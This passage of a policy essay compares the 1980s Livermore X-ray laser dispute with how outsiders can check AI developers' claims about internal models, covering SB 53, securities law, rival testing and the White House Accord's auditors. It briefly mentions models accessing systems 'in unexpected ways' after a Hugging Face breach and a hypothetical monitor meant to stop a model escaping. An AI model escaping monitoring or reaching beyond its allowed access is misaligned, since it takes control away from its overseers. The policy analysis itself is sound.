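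Outsiders cannot repeat a developer's measurements on the models it keeps for its own use, which may be its strongest. They also cannot repeat measurements of the company as a whole, such as how much AI accelerates its R&D, because that depends on what its researchers do with unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see through a customer account. On these subjects, outsiders depend on the developer about as much as Nitze depended on Livermore.

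California's lawmakers considered requiring developers to publish their risk assessments for models in internal use but dropped the requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office may therefore learn about systems the public has never heard of. But the company writes the summary and it covers only catastrophic risk, so it is closer to Livermore's official channel than to a second measurement.

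Releases also limit how long some exaggerations can last. If a company makes big claims about its next model, customers can try it once it comes out. Nobody ever tested Livermore's projected date for Excalibur, because the lab never received the budgets that date depended on. Even with AI models, an official could make a bad decision in the months between a company's forecast and the release.

### Audience and motive

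Livermore reported mainly to the government, which also funded the work and was likely to provide more money if the laser looked more promising. Keyworth could therefore discount Teller's claims, even if he did not know by how much.

An AI company has to satisfy investors, customers, regulators and the public at the same time. Investors and customers reward it for sounding capable, while regulators are less likely to step in if it sounds safe. Investors may take a high figure for AI R&D acceleration as a sign that the company is pulling ahead, and a regulator may take the same figure as a sign that it is close to a dangerous threshold. Someone who knows only that the company has a motive to shade the figure cannot tell whether to adjust it up or down, so in this respect its self-reports are harder to interpret than Teller's letters.

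A company that sells shares to the public has an added reason to list dangers, which is to protect itself if investors sue. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus promoted the company's commercial promise but also warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence that a company is worried than the same warning in an internal email.

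A developer with several audiences does produce more documents to compare. Teller's letter to Nitze was secret, and Woodruff saw it only because someone leaked it. Anthropic said publicly on 9 November 2026 that its new model had not met the company's threshold for accelerated research. In its prospectus the next day, it counted the threshold as met because of what it expected from future models. Anyone could read the two documents together and ask about the apparent conflict.

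### Rivals

Los Alamos had physicists with security clearances, its own nuclear tests and a reason to look for mistakes, so it could check Livermore's readings itself. A competing AI company can run similar checks on a released model for much less money. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

A competitor cannot normally examine another company's unreleased models, training data or records of how staff use AI. Even access to released models depends partly on the other company's goodwill. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Rivals can therefore help check a company's claims about its products, but can do little to check claims about its internal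 work.

Rival AI companies may also be less eager to find fault with each other than Los Alamos was with Livermore. An error at Livermore could help Los Alamos win funds. AI companies compete too, but they all benefit when investors believe that AI is advancing quickly. A company that publicly doubted a rival's forecast might make investors doubt its own.

### Staff

A nuclear weapons designer who left Livermore could do the same work at only one other American laboratory, Los Alamos, where Woodruff eventually went. The University of California managed both laboratories. AI researchers have many more possible employers, including outside groups that evaluate AI companies. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation letter drew wide attention in September 2026, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who change companies learn how more than one of them produces its figures, although they cannot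 freely repeat confidential details.

Owning company shares gives AI researchers a reason not to correct an exaggerated forecast, since the correction may lower the value of their own savings. Woodruff risked his position, but he had no personal stake in a share price that depended on the X-ray laser. Staff at AI companies are still probably freer to leave than he was, but a resignation alone does not show which claim they disputed. Officials learned very little from Woodruff's resignation in 1985.

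### Who can demand evidence

Congress could send GAO into Livermore because the government owned the laboratory and paid for its work. GAO has no general right to read a private company's files. A congressional committee can subpoena them, but individual members can only request them, as Representative Casar and his colleagues did after the Hugging Face breach. Several other bodies have powers over AI companies that had no counterpart in the X-ray laser dispute.

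| Source of the power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Subpoenas for documents and witnesses | Needs the support of the committee or its chair |
| SB 53 | California can seek penalties for some false or misleading statements | Covers catastrophic risk and the company's own safety framework |
| US securities law | Investors can sue; the Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate | Covers statements that matter to investors, and protects many forecasts |
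| EU AI Act | The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and seek fines for misleading answers | Covers general-purpose models on the EU market |
| White House Accord | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

Government AI institutes have the expertise that GAO lacked. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested a Claude model and an OpenAI model before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Officials could run their own measurements instead of comparing two accounts from the developer. But an institute that works by agreement can examine only what the company offers, and a later government can change the institute's role. O'Brien (2026) recalls that President Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office. When Trump announced a new AI policy in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the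 administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### California's rule on false statements

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its ban on misleading people about a company's own safety framework applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The law exempts a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an AI executive as optimistic as Teller told the public that a monitoring system would almost certainly stop a model from escaping. The company would have trouble showing that this statement was reasonable if it had no supporting data, which Batzel admitted was the case for the desk-sized weapon. Wood's briefing to Casey would be easier to defend because his figures matched what the laboratory believed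 at the time.

The maximum penalty is small for a company of this size. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A public finding that a company had misled people might hurt the company more than the fine.

The ban on false statements could also lead a cautious company to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence would rarely count as a false statement. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But the law does not require executives to disclose anything in a speech or a briefing.

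### Securities law

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Fraud rules already applied to its private share sales, but far more people can now sue if it misleads them. Someone who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive. For most other public statements, an investor has to prove intent or something close to it.

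Congress made an exception for forecasts in 1995. It generally protects a listed company if the company labels a statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This is a more demanding version of Batzel's defence that Teller's letters contained qualifiers. The exception does not apply to initial public offerings, so it does not cover the forecast about future models on which Anthropic based the announcement in its prospectus, though it could cover the same forecast if Anthropic made it next year.

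In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered when a company must tell investors about internal disagreement. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful does not mislead investors merely by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts, if six senior colleagues had approved. It might well mislead them if it said this against its lawyers' advice. Woodruff ran the X-ray laser programme, so his objection was more like the lawyers' advice than the junior lawyer's doubts. If a listed company gave investors a forecast that the head of the relevant programme considered "very unlikely", it might have to mention the disagreement.

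Teller made his claims in secret letters to officials. Securities law mainly covers what reaches investors, so a similar private briefing by an AI executive could easily fall outside it. A separate federal law, which already existed in the 1980s, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the government on a matter important to its work. It does not cover someone who believes what they say. No inquiry found that Teller disbelieved his forecasts, so neither law would clearly have applied to the letters that started the dispute.

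### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, outside assessments and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The document is one page long and sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

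The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Each is to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

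These auditors probably won't check what developers report about their own models' capabilities. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a response to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Duball writes that the Accord also calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities, so an auditor with a broad brief could ask whether the company measures them properly. The company seems to decide whether the auditor gets such a brief.

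Little is known about how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. The announced commitments also do not specify what the auditors will be allowed to see.

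An auditor under the Accord works for an organisation with a stake in the findings, as James Kane did at the University of California. Representative Ro Khanna wants the AI auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would make an unwelcome finding harder to suppress, though it would not make an auditor more skilled.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, proposed stricter terms eleven days before the Accord. Evaluators would have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings. Companies would also let them report how their conclusions differed from those of other evaluators and of the company's employees. GAO's report on the X-ray laser did not give Congress the number of Livermore scientists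 on each side, which a report that met these terms could have included.

State laws will eventually add some rules for AI audits. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), unregistered auditors may work until 1 January 2029, when a state register is due, and the register covers only assessments of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The register might therefore not cover an audit of whether a company had described its progress accurately. Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

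David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The same objection applies to rules on false statements. A court might establish years later that a company had misled an official, but the official may need to know before acting, as Nitze did before his trip with the Secretary of State.

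### Objections to using the precedent

The Livermore dispute is a single case, known partly because someone leaked a personnel complaint. Corrections that reached officials quietly would have left much less trace, so the case cannot show how often laboratories mislead governments, let alone how often AI companies do. But one case is enough to show how a check can fail. GAO compared two accounts from the same laboratory without verifying either, and another auditor could make the same mistake with a company's risk report and its prospectus.

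This is also a narrower use of nuclear history than some writers on AI have made. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how states could check that rivals were keeping an agreement. Arms inspectors look for work that a foreign government may be hiding, whereas at Livermore the US government was receiving favorable reports from its own laboratory and had little way of finding out who disagreed.

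The case that the checks failed depends only partly on whether Teller's letters were reasonable. Accounts differ on what went wrong. Kane saw an honest difference of opinion, and GAO found that most of the disputed statements matched official ones. If Teller's forecasts were sound, the missing correction did less harm. But McFarlane received Teller's date for Super-Excalibur without Woodruff's objection, whichever of them was right about the physics. Nobody disputes the false signal in the power readings, and it would have misled officials even if Teller and Woodruff had agreed about everything.

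Most of the statements Woodruff disputed were forecasts, whereas many reports about AI describe existing systems that people can test. The comparison is therefore weak for a benchmark score on a released model. It is stronger for the claims that matter most to governments planning ahead, such as how soon AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic based its announcement of 10 November on what it expected from future models, which an auditor in 2026 could not measure, just as GAO could not measure Super-Excalibur.

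Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to remove, because it makes Woodruff look right and Teller look reckless simply because nobody built the weapon. Lost funding and the end of the Cold War could have stopped even a feasible weapon, and Woodruff himself thought Excalibur achievable with more money. His own memo of January 1984 also undercut part of his objection to Teller's letter to Keyworth. The fairest evidence is what people wrote before they knew the outcome, especially Woodruff's unsent drafts and Keyworth's warning to the White House.

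The dispute is an even worse guide to which side to believe about AI. METR complained that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave the public too little information about how fast the company was progressing. Someone who learned from Livermore to distrust the optimists might wrongly assume that AI companies always exaggerate their progress.
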